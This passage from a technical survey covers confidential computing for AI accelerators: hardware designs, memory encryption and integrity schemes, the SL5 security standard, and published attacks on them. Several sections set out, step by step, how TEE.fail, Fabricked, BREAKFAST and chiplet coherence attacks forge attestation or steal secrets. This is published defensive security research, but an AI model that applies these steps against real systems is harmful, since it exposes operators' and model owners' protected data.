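The prototype is weakest against an attacker with physical access to the board. The CCU is a separate STMicroelectronics microcontroller that reaches the IPU through another chip, whose firmware must also be trustworthy. ITX also leaves the links between IPUs unencrypted. Holding the 60 GB example model entirely in on-chip memory would take at least 67 IPUs, so its activations would cross many of those links. Vaswani and colleagues argue that a later chip could fix both problems by including the root of trust and more encryption engines.

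That later chip had not arrived when Vaswani, Volos and colleagues published the work again in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023). They had taped out the IPU in 2020 but still described "significant work" between the prototype and a product. Four of the paper's twelve authors had moved to other companies. The paper called the prototype the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing, but the one that reached customers was NVIDIA's H100, which relies on a trusted CPU.

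ITX also did not address chat services. For inference, Vaswani and colleagues suggest pairing the IPU with a protected CPU environment that prepares and encrypts the data, which would put the CPU maker back in the trusted computing base.

### Ascend-CC

Ascend-CC (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, also leaves the CPU out of the trusted computing base. Thiergart and colleagues highlight that the device controls access to its own memory and that its firmware attests the sequence of tasks.

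The SL5 Standard requires an accelerator to isolate memory from the host by withdrawing the host's access to a region before decrypting data there, and restoring access only after it has finished encrypting the results. If either pair of steps were reversed, the host could read plaintext in between. The accelerator has to enforce this isolation itself, because a host that could change the access settings could restore its own access while the data was decrypted.

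A neural network runs as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications. If the host submits them one by one, it could skip, repeat or rearrange them even when every operation is genuine. Task attestation addresses this problem by using firmware that has the approved sequence and can reject any other. ITX largely avoids the problem because the compiled program fixes the order of operations on an IPU.

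An experiment on a much smaller chip shows why it helps to check a task as a whole. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) puts a hardware gate between a processor and a simple accelerator for matrix multiplication. In a software model, a rule that checked each command separately let through jobs stitched together from two approved ones, while a rule that checked complete jobs let none through. On the chip itself, with a language model running, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or replayed ones. It added about 10 microseconds per job, or roughly 2 milliseconds for each pass of the model, which needs 210 jobs. The gate doesn't encrypt the accelerator's data, so it could supplement a design like Ascend-CC but not replace it.

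In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still called Ascend-CC a "research architecture". They cited no measurements of its speed and listed as an open question whether task attestation is feasible for training, inference and fine-tuning.

### ccAI and existing accelerators

ITX and Ascend-CC both need support inside the accelerator. Another approach puts the protection in a separate device on the PCIe connection, so it can work with existing accelerators.

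*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an early design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted components. Its security controller is a small computer with its own processor, memory and disk. It runs the accelerator's ordinary driver, decrypts the data that owners send, and switches accelerators between a secure and an insecure group. The accelerator must also be trusted, because it works on the plaintext and could leak it, although the paper calls the controller the only unit that needs to be trusted.

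ccAI (2025) keeps the driver on the host and makes the controller simpler. As El-Hadedy describes it, the controller sits between the host and an unmodified accelerator, and filters and checks every PCIe packet on behalf of a CVM. Because many kinds of accelerator use PCIe, the same controller can serve different makes. A layer of software in the CVM handles the protection, so drivers and applications can stay as they are.

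ccAI keeps the CPU in the trusted computing base, and a broken CVM would expose the model, as it would in NVIDIA's design. ccAI also checks packets one at a time, so part of a job may already have reached the accelerator when a later packet fails. An unmodified accelerator presumably can't decrypt anything, so data would cross the wires between the controller and the accelerator in plaintext. ccAI may still be the only practical option for an operator who already owns thousands of unprotected accelerators.

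### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute* service already runs AI features for Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings, when these features need a larger model than the phone can hold. The models run on TPUs, Google's own accelerators.

Google's technical brief says that on CPUs, the service uses AMD's hardware to encrypt memory and isolate it from the host. For TPUs, the brief describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment), starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The Hacker News (2025) lists some of the measures: nobody can open a command shell on the platform, and the service encrypts memory and restricts which memory each device can reach.

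Google designs the TPU, writes its software and runs the data centre, so the accelerator's maker and the host's operator are the same company. The isolation gives some protection to users who trust Google's hardware but not its administrators. It gives much less to users who distrust the company as a whole, and they have to rely on outside checks.

Google hired NCC Group to carry out the main outside review so far. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the architecture followed by detailed reviews of selected components. According to InfoQ (2025), those components were the software library that sets up encrypted sessions and the relay that hides users' network addresses. Neither component isolates a TPU from its host. According to The Hacker News, the reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as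 low because traffic from many users makes the signal noisy.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote the draft standard. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse it. Security Level 5, a term from RAND, means protection that could plausibly stop an operation with about 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

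Thiergart and colleagues apply their accelerator requirements to "weight enclaves", isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. The developer controls these networks, but the requirements still treat the host as possibly compromised. An accelerator must:

- have a built-in root of trust, with an identity set in hardware and key storage that the host can't reach;
- control access to its own memory, so that even a privileged host can't override it;
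- authenticate other accelerators directly and encrypt everything it exchanges with them;
- run only signed code, including the individual operations that make up a model as well as the firmware;
- resist tampering wherever data is in plaintext, which includes the compute cores and the memory.

Buyers are to write these features into their contracts and test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

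Thiergart and colleagues say that current products fall short in several ways. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and current products can't stop a host from combining approved operations to leak data.

The criticism of Blackwell is fair for the server as a whole, but NVIDIA's GPUs do have their own firewall against the host and check their own firmware. The server still depends on the CPU because the CVM holds the keys and the plaintext and decides which programs the GPU runs. ITX comes closer to the standard on this point because the IPU shuts out the host without the CPU's help, but its prototype would fail the requirements for a built-in root of trust and encrypted links.

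The requirement for tamper resistance may be the hardest to meet. The standard doesn't specify a mechanism for protecting compute cores, so each organisation must choose one based on its own risk assessment. Thiergart and colleagues also say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A developer that wants them by 2028 needs to be negotiating with chip makers already, because chip design takes so long.

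### Who must be trusted in each design

A model owner who mainly fears an intruder with control of the host gains most from ITX or Ascend-CC. The ITX prototype is weaker against a technician with probes because it replaces trust in the CPU with trust in the board. Some entries in the table, including those for compilers outside ITX, are inferences from how the designs work rather than their designers' explicit claims.

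| Design | CPU maker | Accelerator maker | Driver | Compiler | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the CVM | Yes, for the GPU programs it produces | Partly: the mode encrypts PCIe traffic, but CPU makers don't promise to withstand tampering with the memory bus |
| ITX prototype | No | Yes, and the maker of the root-of-trust chip | No | Yes | Yes, including the links between IPUs |
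| Ascend-CC | No | Yes | No | Yes, and whoever approves the sequence of tasks | Unclear |
| ccAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the CVM | Yes | Yes, including the security controller |
| Private AI Compute | Yes (AMD) | Yes (Google) | Yes (Google) | Yes (Google) | Yes (Google) |

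## Encrypting and checking memory

Data in memory chips outside the processor needs separate mechanisms for confidentiality, integrity and freshness. Encryption provides only confidentiality, so memory that a vendor calls "protected" may still be open to tampering or replay.

Published descriptions of server CPUs differ on whether the hardware detects tampering with encrypted memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it detects tampering with a CVM's memory "by replay, corruption, or remapping". Intel says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Both may be right, because hardware can detect tampering by hostile software without protecting against someone who attaches a device to the memory bus.

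### Why AES-XTS repeats itself

Server CPUs encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that turns 16 bytes of plaintext into 16 bytes of ciphertext under a secret key. According to Gu and colleagues, each CVM has its own temporary key, and the AES engine is in the memory controller on the CPU's die. Data is therefore plaintext inside the processor and encrypted when it leaves.

With AES alone, the same 16 bytes would look the same everywhere in memory, and an observer could pick out every block of zeros. The AES-XTS mode prevents this by mixing in the address. In simplified form:

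T = E(K₂, address)

C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, E is the AES cipher, and K₁ and K₂ are secret keys. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The tweak T depends only on K₂ and the address.

Suppose blocks are only 4 bits long and the tweak for address 5 is 0110. A program writes 0011 to address 5. The processor computes 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101, the cipher turns 0101 into 1110, and 1110 ⊕ 0110 gives the ciphertext 1000. If the program later overwrites the block and then writes 0011 again, the ciphertext is again 1000, because the key, address and value are the same. At address 6, where the tweak might be 1001, the same value would give a different ciphertext.

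An observer who sees the ciphertext 1000 return to address 5 learns, without any key, that the old value has returned. If the program stores only a few possible values there, the observer can work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Sakurai considers this repetition a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two physical attacks disclosed in 2025.

### Counters, authentication codes and hash trees

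To stop ciphertexts from repeating, the processor can add a version number that goes up with every write. Xuan, Wang and colleagues, in *SeDA*, give the usual formula for accelerators, known as counter mode:

C = P ⊕ E(K, address || version)

The cipher's output acts as a one-time pad, a random-looking string that hides the data. If the pad is 1011 for version 1 and 0100 for version 2, the value 0011 becomes 1000 in version 1 and 0111 in version 2. The processor can save time by computing the pad while the data is still on its way from memory.

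The processor must never use a pad twice. If it encrypts P₁ and P₂ with the same pad, the pad cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who can reset a version number can force this to happen, so the version numbers need protection too.

Encryption alone doesn't reveal tampering. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knows the file's layout can reverse the sign of a weight without knowing its value. With AES-XTS, changing a bit scrambles the whole 16-byte block, but the processor still accepts the result.

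To detect such changes, the processor can store a keyed check value, called a message authentication code (MAC), with each block:

tag = MAC(K, data || address || version)

Including the address in the tag calculation stops an attacker from moving a valid block and its tag to another address. Including the version number helps against replay only if the processor can verify the current version number. If the version numbers are stored in the same external memory as the blocks, an attacker can restore an old block together with its old tag and version number, and the check will succeed.

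A hash tree solves this by condensing all the version numbers into one value that stays on the chip. For four blocks with versions v₁ to v₄:

h₁₂ = H(v₁ || v₂)

h₃₄ = H(v₃ || v₄)

root = H(h₁₂ || h₃₄)

Suppose v₁ is 8 and an attacker sets it back to 7. The processor recomputes h₁₂ and then the root, and the result differs from the root on the chip. The attacker can also restore the old h₁₂, but can't change the root on the chip. Older designs built the tree over the data, while a later variant, the Bonsai Merkle tree, covers the version numbers, which take up less space.

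| Attack | Protection |
|---|---|
| Reading a block | Encryption |
| Noticing that an old value has returned to an address | Encryption with a version number that changes on every write |
| Changing a block | Authentication code |
| Moving a valid block to another address | Authentication code that covers the address |
| Putting back an old block with its old code and version number | Version numbers on the chip, or a hash tree with its root on the chip |

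None of these protections hides the address of each access or whether it was a read or a write. Lee and colleagues note that someone who probes the bus can observe both.

### What this costs for a 60 GB model

Ciphertext is as long as plaintext, so AES-XTS needs no extra storage. Authentication codes do. With an 8-byte code for every 64-byte block, the 60 GB example model needs

60 GB × 8 / 64 = 7.5 GB

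or 12.5% more memory. On an H100 with 80 GB, that would reduce the space left for prompts, activations and the KV cache from 20 to 12.5 GB. Version numbers of 56 bits, a size that Xuan and colleagues use for a design based on Intel's SGX, would take another 6.6 GB. The hash tree would need still more. If each node covered eight others, a tree over the model's 940 million or so blocks would have about ten levels, although the processor can stop climbing at any node it has already checked and kept on the chip.

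Larger blocks need much less memory for codes. One 8-byte code per 4 KB takes up about 0.2%, or 0.12 GB. But the processor has to read all 4 KB to check any part of it, and recompute the code over the whole block after changing a few bytes. This suits weights, which the accelerator reads in long runs and doesn't change, but suits the KV cache less well because the cache grows by a small amount with every token.

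The time to fetch the codes often matters more than the space they occupy. An accelerator already waiting for memory slows down further if 12.5% more data has to cross the same connection.

### Using what an accelerator knows about its model

A CPU needs stored version numbers because it can't predict what a program will write next. A neural network runs its layers in a fixed order, so the accelerator can work out how many times it has written each layer's output. The accelerator can then compute the version number from its position in the job instead of fetching it from memory.

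Weights are simpler still because the accelerator writes them once, when it loads the model, and afterwards only reads them. A single version number on the chip can therefore cover all 60 GB without a tree. Within a session, an attacker has no older version to put back, and using a new key or version number at the next load makes copies from earlier sessions useless.

MGX (2022) uses this method. According to Xuan and colleagues, it generates version numbers from the accelerator's on-chip state and checks integrity over larger blocks. GuardNN, by the same researchers, is a complete accelerator design that adapts memory protection to neural networks. Xuan and colleagues say it has a small trusted computing base and low overhead, but they did not test it.

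The SeDA design reduces the overhead of authentication codes by XORing the codes of all the blocks in a layer into one. It can also combine the layers' codes into a single code for the whole model's weights. These few values can stay on the chip.

XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could shuffle a layer's blocks without changing the combined code. SeDA prevents this by including each block's address, version, layer and position in that block's code. The accelerator still can't verify a layer until it has read all of it, or the whole model until the end of a run, so it has to hold back its output until the check succeeds. gpt-oss-120b reads only some of its sub-networks for each token, so a separate code for each sub-network would be more practical than a single code for the whole model.

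Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 neural networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and one on a Samsung phone chip. The table gives the average slowdown compared with no protection.

| Design | Block size | Server chip | Phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on SGX: stored version numbers, codes and a tree | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| Based on SGX | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% |
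| MGX: stored codes only | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA: combined codes | Chosen to suit each layer | Under 1% | Almost none |

With 64-byte blocks, removing the version numbers and the tree halves the slowdown. On the server chip, the SGX-based design increased memory traffic by 30%, MGX by 12.5% and SeDA by 0.12%. SeDA's advantage over MGX with 512-byte blocks is three to five percentage points on the server chip, much smaller than the paper's headline improvement of over 12%.

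The results are little evidence of how fast a current language model would run. Most of the test networks are small models for tasks such as recognising images or speech, and the simulated server chip reads memory at 20 GB/s, while an H100 reads its HBM at more than 3 TB/s. An H100 would need roughly 200 encryption engines to keep up if each ran at 16 GB/s, the speed of those in Graphcore's ITX.

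SeDA also tries to avoid this multiplication of engines by using one AES engine for a whole block. Using the same pad for each 16-byte piece would be unsafe, because an attacker could guess that the most common value is zero, recover the pad and decrypt the rest. SeDA instead XORs the pad with the round keys, values that AES derives from its main key:

padᵢ = pad ⊕ kᵢ

SeDA's encryption looks too weak. The difference between two pads, kᵢ ⊕ kⱼ, is the same in every block. An attacker who knows the full contents of one block can compute these differences and use them on all the others, which brings back the original problem. The differences also reveal relationships among the round keys, so the main key may be at risk too. A chip maker could still combine SeDA's integrity checks with ordinary counter-mode encryption, but this would need more encryption engines.

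### HyperTheft, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Weights don't change during service, so the ciphertext at each of their addresses stays the same and reveals little about them. But activations change, and they depend on the weights. *HyperTheft*, an attack from 2024, exploited this connection against neural networks inside CPU-based trusted execution environments. The attacker observed how ciphertexts in memory changed while a network ran, and used the patterns to generate weights that made another network behave much like the original. The attack needed no device on the memory bus, because a hostile hypervisor could read the ciphertext directly.

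AMD's Zen 5 server processors can now hide a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor. An attacker can still read the ciphertext from the wires between the processor and its memory modules by using a memory-bus interposer, a device placed between a memory module and the motherboard to record or alter the traffic.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, altered memory traffic with an interposer that made several addresses refer to the same place in memory. According to Intel, this let the researchers read and write arbitrary memory protected by SGX. They demonstrated the attack on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, another attack from the same period, only recorded the traffic and used repeated ciphertexts to build a dictionary of the values they encrypted.

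*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this passive method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000 using second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of the operating system's kernel. He says the attack takes three minutes. A cloud provider or the owner of a server already has both kinds of access, whereas an outside intruder would struggle to get physical access.

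On an Intel server, the researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports for SGX and TDX. One signing operation was enough, because repeated ciphertexts revealed which values the signing code was using. The server had the status "UpToDate", meaning it was fully patched according to Intel's own checks. With this key, they could sign any report they liked.

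Better protection for Intel's attestation software wouldn't be enough, because the researchers separately took a private key directly from an application, Secret Network. Its nodes share a master key for confidential contracts, and the private key gave the researchers access to it without a forged report. On AMD's Zen 5, with ciphertext hiding available, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running in a CVM, even though that version's running time doesn't depend on the key, a standard defence against timing attacks.

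The two attacks need different defences. Battering RAM works only if the processor accepts data from the wrong place in memory, and an authentication code can detect that. Intel says that a cryptographic integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against it. An authentication code doesn't stop TEE.fail, because the attacker doesn't change any data. Hiding repeated values from the attacker would require ciphertext that differs on every write.

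The first version of Intel's SGX had such a design. Chuang and colleagues explain that it was dropped from server processors to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. This change made server memory encryption useful for large models but weaker against physical attackers.

### How a forged CPU report exposes a GPU's work

TEE.fail made an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report useless by removing the CPU guarantee that the report depends on. It did not extract any key from the GPU or read its memory.

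Normally, genuine software in the CVM checks that the GPU it is connected to signed the report. With a forged CPU report, there may be no CVM at all, and the attacker's software can skip that check. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX. They obtained a valid attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting code notebooks and a front end for language models, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any hardware protection.

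For the 60 GB example model, a key broker would receive two reports with valid signatures and release the weight key to an ordinary program. The machine's owner could then copy the decrypted weights from CPU memory without touching the GPU. Schneier concludes that NVIDIA's confidential computing can no longer be trusted because of the attack. That is right for a machine controlled by unknown people, but too broad when the model owner can verify the machine's location and owner, since the attack requires physical access to the server.

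### Intel's and AMD's position

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel says it excluded them in a 2021 paper on SGX for servers with several processors, and it doesn't plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says researchers extended the method to 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but it leaves the exclusion unchanged. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation.

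Chuang and colleagues reply that the exclusion doesn't match how people use the technology. The vendors assume that a data centre's operator keeps the server physically secure, but many customers choose confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets from BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, and trade ahead of its users without detection.

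Intel and AMD had said in advance that their protections don't cover these attacks. That exclusion was easier to accept when the attacks seemed to require a specialised laboratory. The equipment for TEE.fail costs far less than the server, and a set of model weights could be worth many times more than that equipment.

A fix will require new hardware. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption engine through a microcode update. Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel dropped the earlier, stronger SGX design for reasons that included performance. For now, Intel and the researchers advise customers to establish who has physical control of the machine, as Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor try to do.

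### Does NVIDIA encrypt HBM?

NVIDIA doesn't encrypt HBM on Hopper, but sources disagree about Blackwell. Chrapek and colleagues list two weaknesses of the H100, unencrypted HBM and unprotected links between GPUs, and say that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, addresses "these issues". They didn't test a B100, but they expected the change to slow it down because memory encryption had added significant overhead on the CPUs they measured. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory, says that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM without encrypting it. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing company, also says that HBM stays in plaintext.

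NVIDIA's documents partly explain the disagreement. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA says that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory DRAM". That card's memory chips are on the board, where someone could attach a probe, while the B200 and B300 have HBM inside the package. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links between GPUs for the B200 and B300, and lists protected input and output on its Blackwell architecture page, but doesn't mention encrypted HBM in either description. Some Blackwell GPUs therefore do encrypt their memory, and Chrapek and colleagues may have been wrong only to extend this to the B100.

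Speed measurements can't establish whether a GPU encrypts its memory. An encryption engine fast enough to keep up with memory would cause little slowdown, and the drop in Yin and Wang's memory test on the B300 could have other causes.

Blackwell GPUs with HBM most likely don't encrypt that memory, but NVIDIA hasn't said so as plainly as it did for Hopper. It is unclear whether Rubin, the next generation, does, because NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes GPU memory in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system as protected without specifying whether that means encryption or access control. A model owner who needs encrypted HBM should ask for the contract to specify encryption.

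NVIDIA's choice relies on HBM sharing a package with the processor. Lee and colleagues explain that this prevents ordinary bus probing, so some researchers trust HBM as if it were part of the processor. Tinfoil describes a stricter rule, under which an attacker can read and write anything outside the die. HBM consists of separate dies, so it would fall outside the trust boundary under that rule. NVIDIA's design instead draws the boundary at the edge of the package.

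The attacks of 2025 partly support that boundary. TEE.fail recovered secrets from encrypted memory on replaceable modules but could not reach the H100's unencrypted HBM. According to *CloakLM*, HBM is left in plaintext because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encryption would slow each access too much. The simulations of MGX and SeDA suggest that extra memory traffic need not prevent HBM encryption, at least for weights, but the number of encryption engines required might.

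Encrypting HBM would protect against someone who reads the memory chips or the wires inside the package. It might not help if a flaw let a hostile program read memory through the GPU's memory controller, because the controller would decrypt the data for that program too. Separate keys for each customer could limit this, as they do for CVMs on a CPU. Without them, protecting the weights from such a program would still depend on the GPU's access controls.

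## Chiplets: trust inside one package

Leaving the H100's HBM unencrypted makes sense only if attackers stay outside the package. But a hostile component could be inside it, because HBM has its own dies and designers increasingly divide the processor into chiplets. A security guarantee for the package therefore depends on every die in it and on the connections between them.

### Why a package contains several dies

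Manufacturers split a large chip into chiplets mainly to improve yield, the share of dies that work. A defect usually ruins the die it falls on. Suppose ten defects each ruin a different die on one wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. If the wafer holds 50 large dies, the factory loses 20% of them. If it holds 200 dies a quarter of the size, the factory loses 5%.

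Chiplets can also save design work, because a company can buy ready-made chiplets and design only the interposer, the layer that connects them (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021, *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*). A passive interposer holds only wires, while an active one also holds logic. The memory-bus interposers used in attacks such as TEE.fail are unrelated devices.

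AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA all sell products made of chiplets. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) write in *2.5D Root of Trust* that one company designs nearly all the chiplets in a given package today and a second company manufactures them. The main exception in AI accelerators is HBM, which comes from memory makers. Williams and colleagues expect a market in which a package combines dies from many companies, some of them untrustworthy. Government agencies that need small numbers of specialised machines could be early customers, because buying dies on the open market costs much less than designing them all.

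Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, an article from the chip-security company Rambus, describes three new risks in such a market. Someone could swap a chiplet for a counterfeit on its way to the assembler. Traffic that used to stay inside one die now crosses wires in the package, where an attacker might observe or alter it. Some dies will also have weaker protections than others, and an attacker needs to compromise only one to get in.

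### How a malicious die can attack the others

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone hides in a chip during its design or manufacture. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) assumes that any chiplet may contain one. A chiplet with a Trojan can snoop (read messages meant for another chiplet) or spoof (send messages under another chiplet's identity). It can also alter messages between two other chiplets, divert them to a third, or read and write shared memory without permission.

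The more complicated attacks exploit cache coherence. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If one core changed a value, the copies in other caches would be out of date. A coherence protocol prevents this by making a core request exclusive ownership of an address before writing to it. The other caches discard their copies and send acknowledgements, and then the core can write. Its cache later sends the new value to main memory, which is called a writeback.

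The operating system decides which program may use which memory, and the core enforces this before it sends a request. The coherence protocol does not check again, so a Trojan in the cache controller, the circuit that sends coherence messages, can issue requests that no core made, without a permission check.

Williams and colleagues describe a forging attack that uses this gap to overwrite another chiplet's data. Suppose a chiplet has stored the weight 0.5 at some address, and a Trojan in a second chiplet wants to replace it with −0.5:

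1. The Trojan watches coherence messages until it learns that the victim is using that address.
2. It requests exclusive ownership of the address, and the other caches discard their copies.
3. It intercepts the acknowledgements, so the cores on its own chiplet never learn of the request.
4. It sends a writeback containing −0.5, which replaces the value in main memory.

When the victim next reads the address, it gets −0.5. The second chiplet never had permission to use that memory, but the protocol worked as designed and raised no error.

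The first step is easiest when the protocol broadcasts ownership requests to every core, as MOESI Hammer does. Other protocols keep a directory of which caches have a copy and notify only those. Chacon and colleagues point out that a Trojan can get around this by first sending a false request to read the address, which adds its cache to the directory.

Two attackers in different chiplets can also use broadcasts to communicate. Chacon and colleagues demonstrated one such attack, GETXspy, in a simulation of eight chiplets with eight cores each. An ordinary program with access to a secret requests ownership of a series of addresses that encode it. A Trojan in another chiplet sees the addresses and decodes them. Every request is legal, so a rule that checks only permissions won't stop the attack. The channel carried up to 4.22 megabits per second. At that rate, the 256-bit key for the 60 GB example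 model would leak in about 61 microseconds, and the weights in about 32 hours.

Without a cooperating program, the same mechanism reveals only which addresses the victim writes to. Those addresses could still be useful for attacking a language model. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* that inference moves weights and activations between chiplets in highly predictable patterns, which a malicious chiplet might use to reconstruct the model's architecture or steal its weights, though they don't demonstrate such an attack. An accelerator whose dies don't keep their caches coherent would not be vulnerable to the coherence attacks, but it would still be vulnerable to ordinary snooping and spoofing.

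### Fabricked: a broken package made of genuine dies

AMD's server processors have several chiplets, connected to each other, to memory and to devices by a network called Infinity Fabric. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changed that network's settings on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor that was already on sale, and forged AMD's attestation reports. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but needs no malicious die or physical access.

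Infinity Fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices. AMD's Secure Processor sets the memory rules before the main cores start, and Schlüter and colleagues found no way to change them. The motherboard's firmware sets the device rules, because its maker knows which devices the board connects. The firmware should then ask the Secure Processor to lock the settings. The attack exploits this division of work:

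1. Malicious firmware skips the request to lock the settings, along with a later message that start-up is complete.
2. The hypervisor adds a device rule for the addresses of the reverse map table, which records who may use each page of memory.
3. The Secure Processor tries to write the table's secure starting values. The false rule sends the writes to a place where no device exists, and the fabric discards them.
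4. The Secure Processor reports success, and the hypervisor removes the false rule.

The table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand. Some of its entries normally stop the hypervisor from changing the table, so without them the hypervisor can give itself access to any page.

Schlüter and colleagues used this access to switch on the debug mode that lets the host decrypt a CVM's memory. The setting is a single bit in an encrypted record. They couldn't choose the decrypted value without the key, but any change to the ciphertext scrambles the decrypted block, so the bit has an even chance of coming out as 1. They repeated the change until it worked, which took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials.

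Researchers forged an attestation report by starting a genuine CVM, saving its encrypted measurement, and copying that measurement over the one for a malicious CVM. The attack succeeded every time. The record holding the measurement is encrypted but has no integrity or freshness check of its own, because AMD relied on the reverse map table to keep the hypervisor from writing to it.

Two errors made the attack possible. The Secure Processor didn't check that the settings were locked, and the fabric applied device rules before memory rules to the Secure Processor's memory traffic, which it doesn't do for the main cores. Neither error depends on the number of dies, so a single die with a configurable network could have the same flaw.

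AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to the missing lock check and does not mention the routing order. AMD released firmware for its main EPYC series in November and December 2025 and disclosed the flaw in April 2026. The advisory lists the minimum firmware version to require in an attestation report. Schlüter and colleagues say the lock alone isn't enough, because malicious firmware could set up the false rule before locking the settings. They say the Secure Processor must also rebuild its own map of memory after the lock and check for overlaps. They expect these two steps to stop the attack even if the routing order stays the same.

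AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and recorded an effect on integrity but none on confidentiality. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets the host decrypt a CVM's memory.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) broke SEV-SNP on Zen 4 and Zen 5 through the same fabric in another way. It redirected the Secure Processor's writes, instead of discarding them, to internal control registers that refuse writes from the host. It used this to disable the check that stops devices from reading a CVM's memory, then forged reports and enabled debug mode. The attacks took 1 to 25 milliseconds. AMD released firmware fixes and rated one of the two flaws at 8.5.

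Giersfeld and colleagues treat the two attacks as examples of a wider class, in which the host reconfigures the network between trusted components instead of breaking the components. It is unclear whether Intel's processors have similar flaws. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't study them because Intel doesn't document how it checks these settings. However, an earlier review by Google's Project Zero did not find TDX vulnerable to malicious motherboard firmware.

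### A security chiplet that authenticates the others

Rambus proposes putting a full root of trust in one die, the Main Security Chiplet, and a smaller one in each of the others. The security chiplet decides which dies the package will accept, and the smaller roots of trust carry out its decisions locally. For a memory-controller chiplet, the process would go roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the chiplet generates or receives an identity key, and its maker certifies it.
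2. When the package starts, the security chiplet checks the certificate and whether anyone has revoked it.
3. The two dies agree on session keys, which protect their messages against reading, alteration and replay.
4. The memory controller verifies its own firmware and sends a measurement to the security chiplet, which can include it in a report on the whole package.
5. The security chiplet applies one set of rules for updates and debug access to every die.

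Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, another article from Rambus, explains why both levels are necessary. If only one die were secure, attackers would target a weaker one, but if each die set its own rules, attackers could exploit the gaps between those rules. Rambus sells both kinds of root of trust, and neither article includes measurements.

UCIe, a standard for connections between chiplets, helps dies from different companies work together. Compatibility doesn't make a die trustworthy, and it may make it easier to swap in a counterfeit that has the right interface. Rambus doesn't say which protocol the dies should use to authenticate each other. SPDM would be a natural choice, because NVIDIA's driver already uses it to set up an encrypted session with a GPU. A UCIe link could carry the SPDM messages and then the traffic encrypted under the resulting keys.

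Encrypting every link in an accelerator would take a lot of hardware. The link to HBM alone would need about as many encryption engines as encrypting the memory itself would, and the memory dies would need their own engines to decrypt what they receive.

Authentication can detect a counterfeit die that has no valid key, but not a Trojan that a dishonest factory adds before the die gets its certificate, because the certificate will be genuine. Link encryption doesn't help against that die either, since the die holds the session keys. Authentication alone would not have stopped Fabricked, in which every die was genuine.

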